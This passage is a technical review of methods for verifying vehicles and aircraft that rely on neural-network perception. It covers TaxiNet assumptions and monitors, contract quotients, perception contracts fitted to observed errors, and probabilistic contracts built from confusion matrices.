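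Suppose the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right. Going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right breaks the heading limit, so only a left turn is safe. Six of the nine possible estimates produce one of the two fatal commands. After step 2, all six lead directly to the error state. Working through the other cells in the same way gives the following requirements:

| True position | True heading | Safe commands | Permitted estimates |
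|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Ahead | All | 9 of 9 |
| Centre | Left | Straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| Centre | Right | Straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| Left | Ahead | Straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| Right | Ahead | Straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| Left | Left | Right | 3 of 9 |
| Right | Right | Left | 3 of 9 |

The modelled aircraft never enters the other two cells, because turning back from an outer band already moves it to the centre.

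A second algorithm reads such requirements off the transitions that lead to the error state. Păsăreanu and colleagues call them local specifications, since each applies to a single image regardless of what came before. Translated back into physical units, the one for the last row concerns images with a true cross-track error between 2.7 and 8 metres and a true heading error between 11.66 and 35 degrees. The estimate must then fall into one of three regions:

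- cross-track error between −2.7 and 2.7 metres, heading error between 11.66 and 35 degrees;
- cross-track error between 2.7 and 8 metres, heading error between −11.67 and 11.66 degrees;
- cross-track error between 2.7 and 8 metres, heading error between 11.66 and 35 degrees.

Only the last region contains the true state. The specification also permits the other two because the controller makes the same left turn for all three. The network may miss either the displacement or the slant, but if it misses both, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

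Mitra and colleagues point out that local specifications resemble perception contracts, since both relate the ground truth to the estimate. Here the seven cells serve as the invariant, and the table gives the permitted estimates for each. A network that meets every local specification also meets the weakest assumption over actuals and estimates. The converse doesn't hold, because a network that always keeps the aircraft in the centre band can meet the weakest assumption however badly it would misjudge the right band. Local specifications are still easier to use, because a tester can check them on separate labelled images instead of whole runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest training networks to produce any permitted estimate instead of the exact one, but they did not try this. Their industrial partner was using the specifications to help write requirements for the network.

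### Finer grids, and what a grid leaves out

The model of controller and aircraft for this grid has 99 states, since it also counts intermediate stages such as a command on its way to the aircraft. The assumption over estimates alone has 7. Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with narrower position bands on a laptop:

| Position bands | States in the model | States in the assumption | Time in seconds |
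|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

With 101 bands and three heading ranges, the network has 303 possible outputs. The size of the assumption grows in proportion to the number of bands, but the time needed to compute it grows much faster, increasing 28-fold from 51 bands to 101. The proposed remedy, if the computation becomes too slow, is to merge outputs that have the same effect on the controller.

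The guarantee applies to the modelled aircraft, and one cell can contain aircraft in very different situations. An aircraft 3 metres to the right and pointing 12 degrees outwards shares a cell with one that is 7.9 metres to the right and pointing 30 degrees outwards. A left turn keeps both on the taxiway in the model, but a real aircraft in the second position would leave the taxiway before it had time to turn. An aircraft in the right band that is "pointing ahead" can also go straight forever in the model, but a heading of 11 degrees counts as ahead and, at 5 metres per second, carries a real aircraft nearly a metre sideways every second. Narrower position bands don't solve this, because the heading still has only three ranges.

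A sound grid needs a transition to every cell that any aircraft in the current cell might enter, as in the reachable-set method of Katz and colleagues. The algorithm would then mark the cell "right, pointing right" as lost and forbid the estimates that lead into it, which would make the requirement on the network stricter.

In other respects the coarse grid is already too strict. Each band is more than 5 metres wide, so the aircraft needs almost two seconds to cross one even at the steepest permitted heading. In the model a single estimate can move the aircraft that far, whereas a real network would process many images in that time and one bad estimate would do little harm. Cell boundaries also make the local specification reject some small errors and accept some large ones. If the true values are 2.8 metres and 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres and 11 degrees violates the specification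 because both values fall into a neighbouring range. If the true values are 7.9 metres and 30 degrees, an estimate of −2.6 metres and 12 degrees satisfies it.

### A monitor that receives only estimates

An assumption that refers to actual values can't be checked during taxiing, because the aircraft has only the network's estimate of its position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also ran the algorithm with an alphabet of estimates alone. The resulting assumption can run as a monitor beside the network and raise an alarm at the first estimate that violates it.

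Removing actions from the alphabet can only make the assumption more restrictive. One sequence of estimates may now correspond to several true positions, and step 3 permits the sequence only if it is safe for all of them. In some systems no sequence meets this condition, so the assumption is empty.

In the taxiing model, the restriction makes no difference. The starting cell is known and every command has exactly one outcome, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the position. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven cells in the table, and it computes the aircraft's expected position from the commands so far. Real aircraft are less predictable. Suppose a gust could cancel a turn. After a right turn from the starting cell, the aircraft might be in the right band pointing right or still in the centre pointing ahead. The monitor would have to require an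 estimate that produces a left turn, the only command that is safe in the right band. If the aircraft were still in the centre, a correct estimate would set off the alarm.

To find out how often the alarm would sound, they replaced the unrestricted network with a probabilistic model of TaxiNet's errors, based on 11,108 images. They analysed it with PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, ending each run as soon as the monitor detected a violation. They confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke a safety limit. For both versions of the network they examined, the probability that the monitor detects a violation tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate version.

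A limit of 1 is expected for any network with a lasting risk of violations. At a constant risk of 1% per step, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. The speed of the increase is more informative, and TaxiNet's error rates are substantial. According to the published rates, when the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the network assigns both values to the correct range only 31% of the time. It satisfies the local specification 74% of the time, so tolerating harmless errors helps a great deal, but about one estimate in four would still trigger the monitor in that cell, and safety would then depend on the aircraft being able to stop.

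### Composing and dividing contracts

TaxiNet has one unknown component and a small finite model. For systems with many components, researchers have developed an algebra of assume-guarantee contracts, in which finding the requirement on a missing component resembles division.

One contract refines another if it accepts every environment that the other accepts and guarantees at least as much. Composition calculates the contract of two connected components from their individual contracts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for such calculations, gives an example with two components in series. The first turns an input i into an output o and guarantees o ≤ i if i ≤ 2. The second turns o into o′ and guarantees o′ ≤ o if o ≤ 1. Together they guarantee o′ ≤ i, but only for i ≤ 1, since a larger input could violate the second component's assumption.

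The quotient goes the other way. Given a contract (A, G) for the whole system and a contract (A₁, G₁) for the existing part, it is the least demanding contract for the missing part that makes the whole system meet (A, G). If G₁ is read as "G₁ holds whenever A₁ does", the quotient is:

- Assumption: A and G₁
- Guarantee: G and A₁, whenever the assumption holds

The missing component may rely on the system's assumptions about its environment and on the neighbouring component's guarantees. It must satisfy the system's guarantees and the neighbouring component's assumptions.

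In the *Pacti* example, the system must guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1 for inputs i ≤ 1. An existing component guarantees o ≤ 2i for i ≤ 2, and the missing component receives o and produces o′. The quotient requires o′ ≤ o + 1 whenever o ≤ 2. This is enough because o + 1 is at most 2i + 1, and o never exceeds 2 when i is at most 1. The quotient doesn't contain i because the missing component never receives it. Eliminating such variables is the main computational work. The tool may return a somewhat stricter contract than the exact quotient to keep the result short and readable.

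Engineers who write requirements by hand easily forget A₁. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) studies a warehouse robot whose perception module locates nearby people within a stated error, but only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. The missing component is the steering software. A requirement only to reach the dock and stay 0.4 metres away from people would allow this software to turn the robot too fast, ruining the position estimates it depends on. Tests with a perfect stand-in for perception can't expose this fault, because the stand-in works at any turning rate. The quotient includes the turning limit automatically.

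The 2023 version of Pacti works with linear inequalities, which do not represent time. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extend it to GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract can specify what holds at the start, what holds at every step and what must happen again and again. Their example is an emergency-braking system for a car measured to be d metres from an obstacle. The car's speed at the next step may be at most d − 1 metres per second, which leaves a metre of clearance after one second. The existing component is the vehicle, whose speed stays within 0.5 metres per second of the commanded speed u. The quotient, a contract for the software that chooses u, requires u ≤ d − 1.5. It also requires a command of at least 2 metres per second again and again while the road is clear, because a car that stood still would satisfy the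 upper limit on u.

The example treats the measured distance as correct, but dividing once more would give a requirement on perception. Suppose the software always commands u = y − 2, where y is the estimated distance. Then u ≤ d − 1.5 holds exactly when y ≤ d + 0.5, so perception may overestimate the distance by at most half a metre. The progress clause requires y to reach at least 4 metres again and again on a clear road, which rules out a network that always reports an obstacle just ahead.

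Computing the quotient and a composition of three components took a median of 0.93 seconds. The results are sound but often stricter than necessary, because the exact answer may not be expressible in GR(1). Narter and colleagues found no unsound results in tests on random problems, but for the kind of elimination that produces a quotient's guarantees, only 35% of the answers to nontrivial problems were exact.

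A requirement can also be consistent but impossible to meet. Damera and colleagues warn of this because the algebra ignores what a component can observe and when. In TaxiNet, for example, an aircraft in the left band pointing left needs an estimate that produces a right turn, and one in the right band pointing right needs an estimate that produces a left turn. If fog is so thick that the camera records the same grey image in both cells, a network that judges each image separately gives the same estimate for both, so it violates the requirement in at least one of them.

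### Does the worst case ask too much?

Păsăreanu and colleagues call their view of perception pessimistic, since their model allows any estimate in any position. They defend it by arguing that even accurate networks can fail badly under attack, in unusual conditions or on images unlike their training data. Results for TaxiNet support this argument. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet assigned headings to the right range for 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. A requirement derived from the aircraft's motion does not depend on lighting.

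The worst-case search itself adds no needless restrictions. The assumption is the weakest one for its alphabet, so relaxing it would allow a network that makes the modelled system fail. It is hard to meet because of the grid, the controller and a safety property that forbids every unsafe run, however improbable. Engineers can change the controller. If it waited for several consistent estimates before turning, isolated errors would be harmless and the algorithm would return a weaker assumption.

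The stronger objection is that the verdict is all or nothing. A network that violates the assumption on one image in a million fails, and so does one that violates it on one in four. Watson and colleagues object that such contracts can't express how safe the system is when the network doesn't meet them, and Mitra and colleagues think guarantees without probabilities may be too strict for realistic settings.

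The quotient can also produce requirements that allow some errors. Incer and colleagues consider a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there. For a distance d between 1 and 10, the system must behave safely towards the pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). If the detector recognises pedestrians at a rate r of at least 0.6, the controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622. Dividing the system's contract by the controller's gives

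r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and never less than 0.6.

The detector must thus recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. A developer can compare these figures with the detector's results on a test set. The numbers are only illustrative because the system contract requires a safety probability of 89% at the shortest distance and 0% at the longest.

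## Fitting a contract to a network's observed errors

A contract derived only from the controller and the dynamics may permit errors the network never makes and forbid errors it often makes. To avoid this, researchers at Illinois use the network's observed errors when building the contract. They run the network on images with known ground truth and look for a contract narrow enough for a safety proof and wide enough to contain the network's estimates. These requirements conflict, and the methods differ mainly in which one they satisfy first.

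### A centre from data and a radius from safety

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, the 2022 journal version of the lane-keeping study, Hsieh, Li and colleagues divide the car's positions and headings into a grid and build a separate piece of the contract for each cell. They find the centre of each piece by linear regression on the images in that cell, for which the true distance and heading are known. The regression gives LaneNet's average estimates of distance and heading as a function of the true values. If LaneNet tends to place the car too far to the right in a cell, the contract shifts to the right there.

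The safety requirement determines the radius. An estimate is harmful if the resulting steering command breaks the invariant. The optimisation program Gurobi searches all true states in the cell and all possible estimates to find the harmful estimate closest to the centre. The radius is slightly less than the distance to that estimate, so the contract contains no harmful estimates. If no estimate can break the invariant, the contract for that cell allows every estimate.

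In the one-dimensional example, the vehicle at position x tolerates any estimate between 2x − 1.6 and 2x + 1.6. Suppose that in the cell of positions from 0.5 to 1, a network's average estimate is 0.9x − 0.1. The nearest harmful estimate is 1.5 − 1.1x below the average. This distance is smallest at x = 1, where it is 0.4, so the radius for the whole cell is 0.4. At x = 0.5 the contract therefore accepts only estimates from −0.05 to 0.75, although anything from −0.6 to 2.6 would be harmless. Splitting the cell at 0.75 makes the contract less restrictive, because the radius for positions from 0.5 to 0.75 rises to 0.675.

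The lane-keeping contracts also improved with smaller cells. With 160 cells instead of 40, several cells contained more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates. The computation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

Nothing in this construction forces LaneNet's estimates to fall within the radius. The 2021 preprint called the result an abstraction, which normally means a set that contains every possible output. The 2022 version calls it an "approximate abstraction", and Hsieh and colleagues measure the quality of the approximation on separate test images, at least 300 per cell. They call the share of estimates that fall inside the contract its precision. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the measured share p̂ can exceed the true share p. With N independent test images, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

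p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2N)

For 300 images and δ = 0.1, the true share is, with 90% confidence, at most 0.062 below the measured one. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so the bound could be wrong for as many as 16 of 160 cells on average.

Precision was lowest near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. This experiment used the strict invariant, under which the car's deviation may never grow. In some cells near the centre, even LaneNet's average estimate broke this invariant, so the contract was empty. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the low-precision region near the centre disappeared. Precision remained low where the car was in real danger because it was far from the centre and pointing outwards.

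Precision was also higher on two-lane roads alone than on a mixture of two-, four- and six-lane roads. LaneNet's estimates vary less when the surroundings vary less, so more of them fit within the same radius.

In another test, Hsieh and colleagues replaced LaneNet's output with estimates drawn at random from the contract and ran the car for 3 seconds from 50 starting points. The car's average deviation was close to its average with the real network. The contract is therefore a reasonable model of LaneNet's typical behaviour, but a safety argument depends on the atypical estimates.

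### Learning a contract from counterexamples

In the example above, harmless estimates extend much further on one side of the average than on the other, so a ball around the average leaves out many of them. Perceptor, a tool by Astorga and colleagues, learns the shape of the contract as well.

The fitting procedure takes a set of pairs, each consisting of the ground truth for an image and the network's estimate. The lane-keeping car's dataset had 24,144 pairs, generated in a simulator with three types of road and two lighting conditions. The farm robot's had 7,733 pairs, generated in five plant fields. Gurobi determined for each pair whether the estimate preserved the invariant. The contract must include every pair in the data whose estimate preserves the invariant, and exclude every pair whose estimate violates it, including pairs not in the data.

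Perceptor searches for such a contract in rounds. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "allowed" or "forbidden". Each question compares a sum or difference of the variables with a constant. Ordinary decision trees may misclassify a few examples, so Astorga and colleagues modified the algorithm to classify every example correctly. Gurobi then looks for an estimate that the tree allows and that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, Perceptor adds the pair to the data as a forbidden example and builds a new tree. The search ends when Gurobi finds no more counterexamples. In most settings the search took 5 to 30 rounds on average, and the longest took 141.

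One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing slightly towards it. Let y be the true distance to the left in metres and θ the true heading in radians, with positive values pointing left. The network's outputs d and ψ are estimates of −y and −θ, so y + d is the position error and θ + ψ is the heading error. The contract is:

- If (y + d) + (θ + ψ) < 0.163, the estimate is allowed when θ + ψ < 0.132.
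- Otherwise, it is allowed when (y + d) + (θ + ψ) < 0.415 and y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859.

A perfect estimate satisfies the first line because both errors are zero. Any estimate that shows the car too far left and pointing too far left also satisfies it, however large the errors, because the controller then only steers harder towards the centre. The contract limits errors in the opposite direction, which make the car steer too little. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract by looking at the network's errors, although people can read it.

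Each region of position and heading had its own contract. In some regions, every training estimate was harmless. In the others, at least one was harmful, and the contract had to include only the harmless ones. The table shows how many regions Perceptor succeeded in. Two-variable contracts use only the errors in position and heading, while four-variable contracts use the true and estimated position and heading separately.

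| System | Invariant | Variables | Regions with only harmless estimates | Regions with some harmful estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2.8 m/s | Strict | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Car, 2.8 m/s | Strict | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Car, 2.8 m/s | Relaxed | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car, 2.8 m/s | Relaxed | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | Relaxed | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
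| Car, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | Relaxed | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Farm robot | Relaxed | 2 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Farm robot | Relaxed | 4 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

(The paper's prose gives 30 of 30 for the fourth row, but its later comparison of methods agrees with the table.)

The extra variables helped most with the farm robot, where the harmful errors apparently depended on the robot's exact position within a region. They did not help with the car at constant speed, where four regions failed. A contract about errors can also be written in terms of the true values and estimates, so suitable contracts existed for those regions, and the search probably had difficulty finding them.

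For the regions in the last column, the network has already violated the contract on some of its training images. Most of these regions lie near the edge of the lane with the car pointing outwards, where the network's mistakes can lead the controller to drive the car off the road. Astorga and colleagues say that both systems are unsafe with their current networks. A contract for such a region describes what a better network would have to do.

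The correctness proofs also have a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds its numbers, so it sometimes returns a "counterexample" that the contract already forbids. Astorga and colleagues check each one with a second solver, Z3, and accept the contract if every counterexample in a round is spurious. They acknowledge that this does not strictly prove the contract safe, because there may be a real counterexample that Gurobi didn't return. A more exact solver could close this gap without any new images.

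To test the contracts on new images, they recorded 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each and 400 runs of the farm robot. They then measured how often the contract was correct, meaning that it allowed a harmless estimate or forbade a harmful one. With the relaxed invariant, it was correct for at least 99.9% of estimates in regions where all the training estimates had been harmless. In the other regions, it was correct for 80% to 89% of estimates for the car and 83% to 99% for the robot. With the strict invariant and four variables, it was correct for only 54% of estimates in the car's more difficult regions.

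Astorga and colleagues also call this measure precision, but it differs from the one Hsieh and colleagues use. If half of a network's estimates were harmful and the contract forbade exactly those, the contract's precision would be 100% by the Perceptor measure and 50% by the older one. The Perceptor measure describes how well the contract separates harmless from harmful estimates, not how often the network meets the contract.

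In a direct comparison, Perceptor took about 95 seconds per region and the older method took about 5. Perceptor's contracts included nearly all the harmless training estimates. The older method's contracts included 95% of them on average in regions without harmful estimates and 51% in the other regions, and they included none in the worst region.

### Fixing the conformance first

Both methods first make the contract correct and then measure how well the network fits it. In 2023 the Illinois group introduced DaRePC, an algorithm that works in the opposite order. It fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates, then tests whether the system is safe under that contract. If the system is not safe, DaRePC restricts the conditions in which it may operate.

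Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, use a later version of the same fitting step. They draw random combinations of states and conditions, generate an image for each, and run the perception module on it. As before, they fit the centre of the contract by regression, but they now fit the radius to the data too, using quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates the average of a quantity, whereas quantile regression estimates the level below which a given share of its values fall. Here, the quantity is the distance between an estimate and the centre. If the share is set to 91%, the radius covers 91% of the sampled estimates. The radius can also vary with the state, for example by growing with the distance from the runway.

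The share in the sample may be higher than the true share, so the method aims slightly above its target. Let ε be the gap between the two and δ the accepted probability that the true share is still below the target. Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of samples gives

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

For a target of 90%, a gap of 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is 6.91 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. Halving the gap would require four times as many, while reducing δ tenfold would add only about 11,500. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the resolution of the images.

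Strictly speaking, the inequality holds only for a contract chosen before the samples are drawn. Li and colleagues fit their contract to a set of samples and then count how many of those same samples fall inside it, which makes the result slightly too favourable. The effect is probably small with tens of thousands of samples and a simple fitted function, but a separate test set, like the one Hsieh and colleagues used, would remove it.

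DaRePC then performs a reachability analysis. From a set of starting states, it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach if the perception module returned any estimate the contract allows. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the region always stays within the safety requirement, the algorithm returns the contract and the conditions for which it was fitted.
- If the region lies entirely outside the requirement at some moment, the algorithm returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
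- If part of the region is outside, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller sets, removes the conditions in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, fits a new contract and tries again.

The last step always keeps one nominal condition, such as clear daylight, in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state. Removing bad conditions reduces the spread of the estimates, which shrinks the radius and narrows the computed region. The group proved that the algorithm eventually reaches one of the first two outcomes if the contract approaches the module's actual output as the conditions narrow and the system meets or violates its requirement with some margin.

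### Safe conditions for a landing aircraft and a racing drone

The first test used a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft has to stay inside boxes that get smaller towards the runway, and it must break off the landing if it leaves them. The group varied the angle of the sun and the brightness of the ambient light, on a scale where 1.0 was normal brightness.

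With a conformance target of 90%, DaRePC found a contract after 12 rounds of refinement, and the contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. All 30 simulated landings in the conditions that the algorithm had kept met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the conditions it had removed failed. For a second, wider set of starting positions, DaRePC returned a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

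The algorithm mostly removed light levels below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed nearly normal light levels, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun's angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians. Glare at those angles made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. In dim light, between 0.4 and 0.6, the sun at the same angles added enough brightness for perception to be reliable. An engineer who tested light and sun angle separately could have missed both effects.

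The second test used a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its perception module is a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the drone's position, updates them with a model of the drone's motion, and keeps those that best match the camera image. The group varied fog and brightness in a simulator that rendered realistic views of their laboratory. Because the module was very sensitive to these conditions, they lowered the conformance target to 70%. After 23 refinements, DaRePC found a contract that contained 72.4% of the samples, for a small range of conditions around clear air and full brightness. All 20 simulated flights within this range were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

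A particle filter fits the definition of a contract less well than a network that processes each image separately, because its estimate also depends on earlier images and the drone's path. The same position can therefore produce different estimates on different paths. For this reason, the group collected its samples along the planned path, and the contract may not describe the filter on another one.

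This evidence supports only limited conclusions about the operating conditions. Thirty landings without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%. Each test also varied only two numbers, and the algorithm can't remove a condition that nobody varied, such as a dirty lens or worn runway markings. Within the conditions the group did vary, the search separated good from bad quite well, since all 50 runs inside the two ranges succeeded and 27 of the 30 outside failed.

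### Contracts that prove convergence

An invariant guarantees that a vehicle never leaves a safe region, but the vehicle may keep moving around inside that region without ever settling. A landing aircraft also has to settle onto its approach path. Li and colleagues address this with Lyapunov perception contracts. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target, much like the deviation in the lane-keeping invariant. If V keeps falling at every state outside a target region, the system converges to that region.

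The first obligation of the contract is the familiar one, that the estimate for every state and condition must lie in M(x). The second says that V must fall whichever allowed estimate the controller receives. With f(x, y) as the rate at which the state changes when the true state is x and the estimate is y, the requirement for every x outside the target region and every y in M(x) is

∇V(x) · f(x, y) < 0

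The left-hand side is the rate of change of V, and the full theorem also requires this rate to stay below a negative bound that depends on the state. Perception errors limit how small the target region can be. In the one-dimensional example, with an error of at most E and a push of at most 0.2 metres, the next position is at most 0.5|x| + 0.5E + 0.2 metres from the line. This bound is less than |x| only if |x| is greater than E + 0.4. Limiting the error to 0.6 metres therefore guarantees convergence to within 1 metre of the line, and limiting it to 0.2 metres guarantees convergence to within 0.6 metres.

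To check the second obligation, Li and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each. They do this with CROWN, a neural network verification tool, which they apply to the controller, the dynamics and the fitted contract, but not to the perception network. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target region, the proof is complete. Otherwise the algorithm removes some conditions and fits a new contract, as in DaRePC.

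They again studied a landing aircraft. This time only its position came from the camera, since gyroscopes can measure orientation directly. The target region corresponded to a position error of at most 3.6 metres from the approach path. One set of images came from the simulator Gazebo, with the same variation in light and sun as before. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with the brightness set between 0.6 and 1 and varying amounts of snow. The algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions for each set. These ranges had irregular shapes, so separate limits on each factor could not describe them.

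The Google Earth images show real airports, so they are a more demanding test than a simulator's generic runway. However, the changes in light and snow were artificial, and the aircraft's motion was simulated in both cases.

### A proof for all estimates and a contract for most

Quanta Magazine's January 2024 article *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the Illinois group had proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. It contrasted these proofs with testing, which can't provide guarantees, and mentioned that Boeing planned to try the method on an experimental aircraft that year. In its own papers, the group proves only that the system is safe if every estimate stays within the contract. Astorga and colleagues write that nobody can formally prove that a network will meet that condition. The contracts in this section were fitted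 to most of a network's estimates, often with known exceptions.

The mismatch is clearest in the paper on Lyapunov contracts. The definition requires the contract to contain the estimate for every state and every condition, but the fitting step guarantees only, with high confidence, that it contains a chosen share of the estimates. A theorem nevertheless states that the algorithm's output is a Lyapunov perception contract, which would follow only if the share were 100%. Hsieh and colleagues similarly conclude that the system is safe in regions where precision exceeds 90%, although up to one estimate in ten may lie outside the contract there. Later in the paper, they warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because precision depends on how they sampled the test images.

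In the landing experiment, the contract left out 7.6% of the sampled estimates, or about 3,000 of 40,000. The proof places no limit on how wrong these estimates are or on where the aircraft goes after receiving one. During the 30 successful landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates violated the contract, an average of about 14 per landing. One aircraft left the region that the analysis had computed as containing every reachable state, which would have been impossible if every estimate had satisfied the contract. It still met its requirement, but the theorem can't be used to explain why.

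Raising the target does not solve the problem, because a higher share needs a larger radius, which widens the computed region until part of it falls outside the safety requirement. The algorithm then has to remove more conditions. For the drone, the group had to set the target as low as 70% to accommodate a sensitive perception module. Sampling also cannot establish a share of 100%. Even if a contract fixed in advance contained all 40,000 estimates in a new sample, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.017% at the confidence level used for the landing.

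The best defence of these contracts is that most violations do no harm. A fitted contract usually excludes many harmless estimates, and a vehicle can often recover from a harmful one if the next few are good. Hsieh and colleagues argued for analysing the whole system partly because physical objects move smoothly, so a safety analysis should be able to overlook an occasional misclassification. But the proofs still require every estimate to conform to the contract. To cover a real network, a theorem would have to allow some violations and account for how often they occur and how long they last.

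## Contracts that state error rates instead of bounds

A network that is accurate in almost every frame can still make large errors in a few. Suppose a lane-keeping network is usually within 0.1 metres of the ground truth, but is off by 3 metres in one frame in 10,000. A bound that covers all its errors has to be at least 3 metres. The vehicle in the one-dimensional example tolerates only 0.6 metres, so that bound is too loose to be useful, and a bound of 0.6 metres would be false. A contract could instead state that the error exceeds 0.6 metres in at most one frame in 10,000, which is true and still useful.

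A contract of this form gives a minimum probability that the estimate lies in M(x), instead of requiring that it always does. The safety guarantee is then also probabilistic, and the hard part is deriving the probability that a whole run is safe from the error rate in single frames.

### From frames to runs

If each estimate conforms with a probability of 99.9% and the frames are independent, a run of 1,000 frames has no violation with a probability of

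0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

At 30 frames per second, 1,000 frames take 33 seconds. DaRePC's landing contract has 92.4% conformance, so even a 30-frame run would be free of violations only 9% of the time.

One can use the union bound to find the acceptable error rate for a given run. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a 99% chance of no violation in 1,000 frames, the violation probabilities of the frames can therefore sum to at most 1%, or 1 in 100,000 per frame.

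The union bound holds whether or not errors in different frames are independent, but the 37% figure assumes they are. In practice, errors in successive frames are correlated. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene in the same light, so a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The control loop adds to the correlation, since a bad estimate can steer the vehicle into a position where the network is less accurate.

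Correlation changes how the violations are distributed over the runs. In each row of the following table, the network violates its contract in one frame in 1,000 on average, and each run has 1,000 frames:

| Pattern of violations | Runs without a violation | Average number of violations in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 1.6 |
| In spells of 10 frames on average | 90% | 10 |
| All frames of a run or none | 99.9% | 1,000 |

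When errors are more correlated, fewer runs contain a violation, but those that do are more dangerous. If the one-dimensional vehicle starts on the line and is pushed to the left throughout, it leaves its safe interval after four consecutive errors of −0.7 metres. When such errors occur in one frame in 1,000, the probability of four in a row is 1 in a trillion if they are independent, but close to 1 in 1,000 if they persist once they start. An error rate per frame is therefore of little use for judging safety unless one also knows how long the errors last.

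### Confusion matrices as transition probabilities

A single violation rate also treats all violations alike, although mistaking a pedestrian for a bin may be less harmful than missing the pedestrian altogether. Developers of image classifiers already record such differences in a confusion matrix, which gives the share of examples of each true class that the network assigns to each possible class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use these shares as probabilities in a model of the whole system. In their example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement (sidewalk) where there may be a pedestrian, another object or nothing. They made up the following matrix to illustrate the method:

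| Network's output | True: pedestrian | True: other object | True: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car's state consists of its speed and the road cell it occupies. For a fixed truth x, the controller's response to each possible output y determines the next state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the matrix entries for all outputs that cause this move:

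Pr(s → s′) = sum of C(y, x) over all y for which the controller moves the car from s to s′

The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that the car meets a requirement written in temporal logic.

Here the car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is beside cell 57, and must not stop otherwise. It can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it starts at 10 cells per step, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The outputs "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The network must therefore give one of these two outputs nine times and then "pedestrian" once, which has a probability of (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, a misplaced decimal point.) A car that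 starts slowly has more chances to recover from a wrong output.

This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. If the network repeated its first output at every step, the car would stop for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%. Correlation helps here because all ten outputs have to be good, whereas it hurt the one-dimensional vehicle because only a series of bad estimates was dangerous. An analysis that assumes independence can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the controller.

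Badithela and colleagues also used the chain to examine a common rule of thumb, that safety-critical detectors should maximise recall, the share of actual pedestrians they detect. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian. But it usually comes with more false alarms, and these made the car more likely to stop for no reason, which violates another requirement.

Using one matrix for all distances is unrealistic because a distant pedestrian occupies only a few pixels. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2023), by the same three researchers, introduces a separate matrix for each range of distances, and the chain switches matrices as the car approaches. This also captures part of the correlation, because errors that persist while an object is far away now appear in the matrix for that distance.

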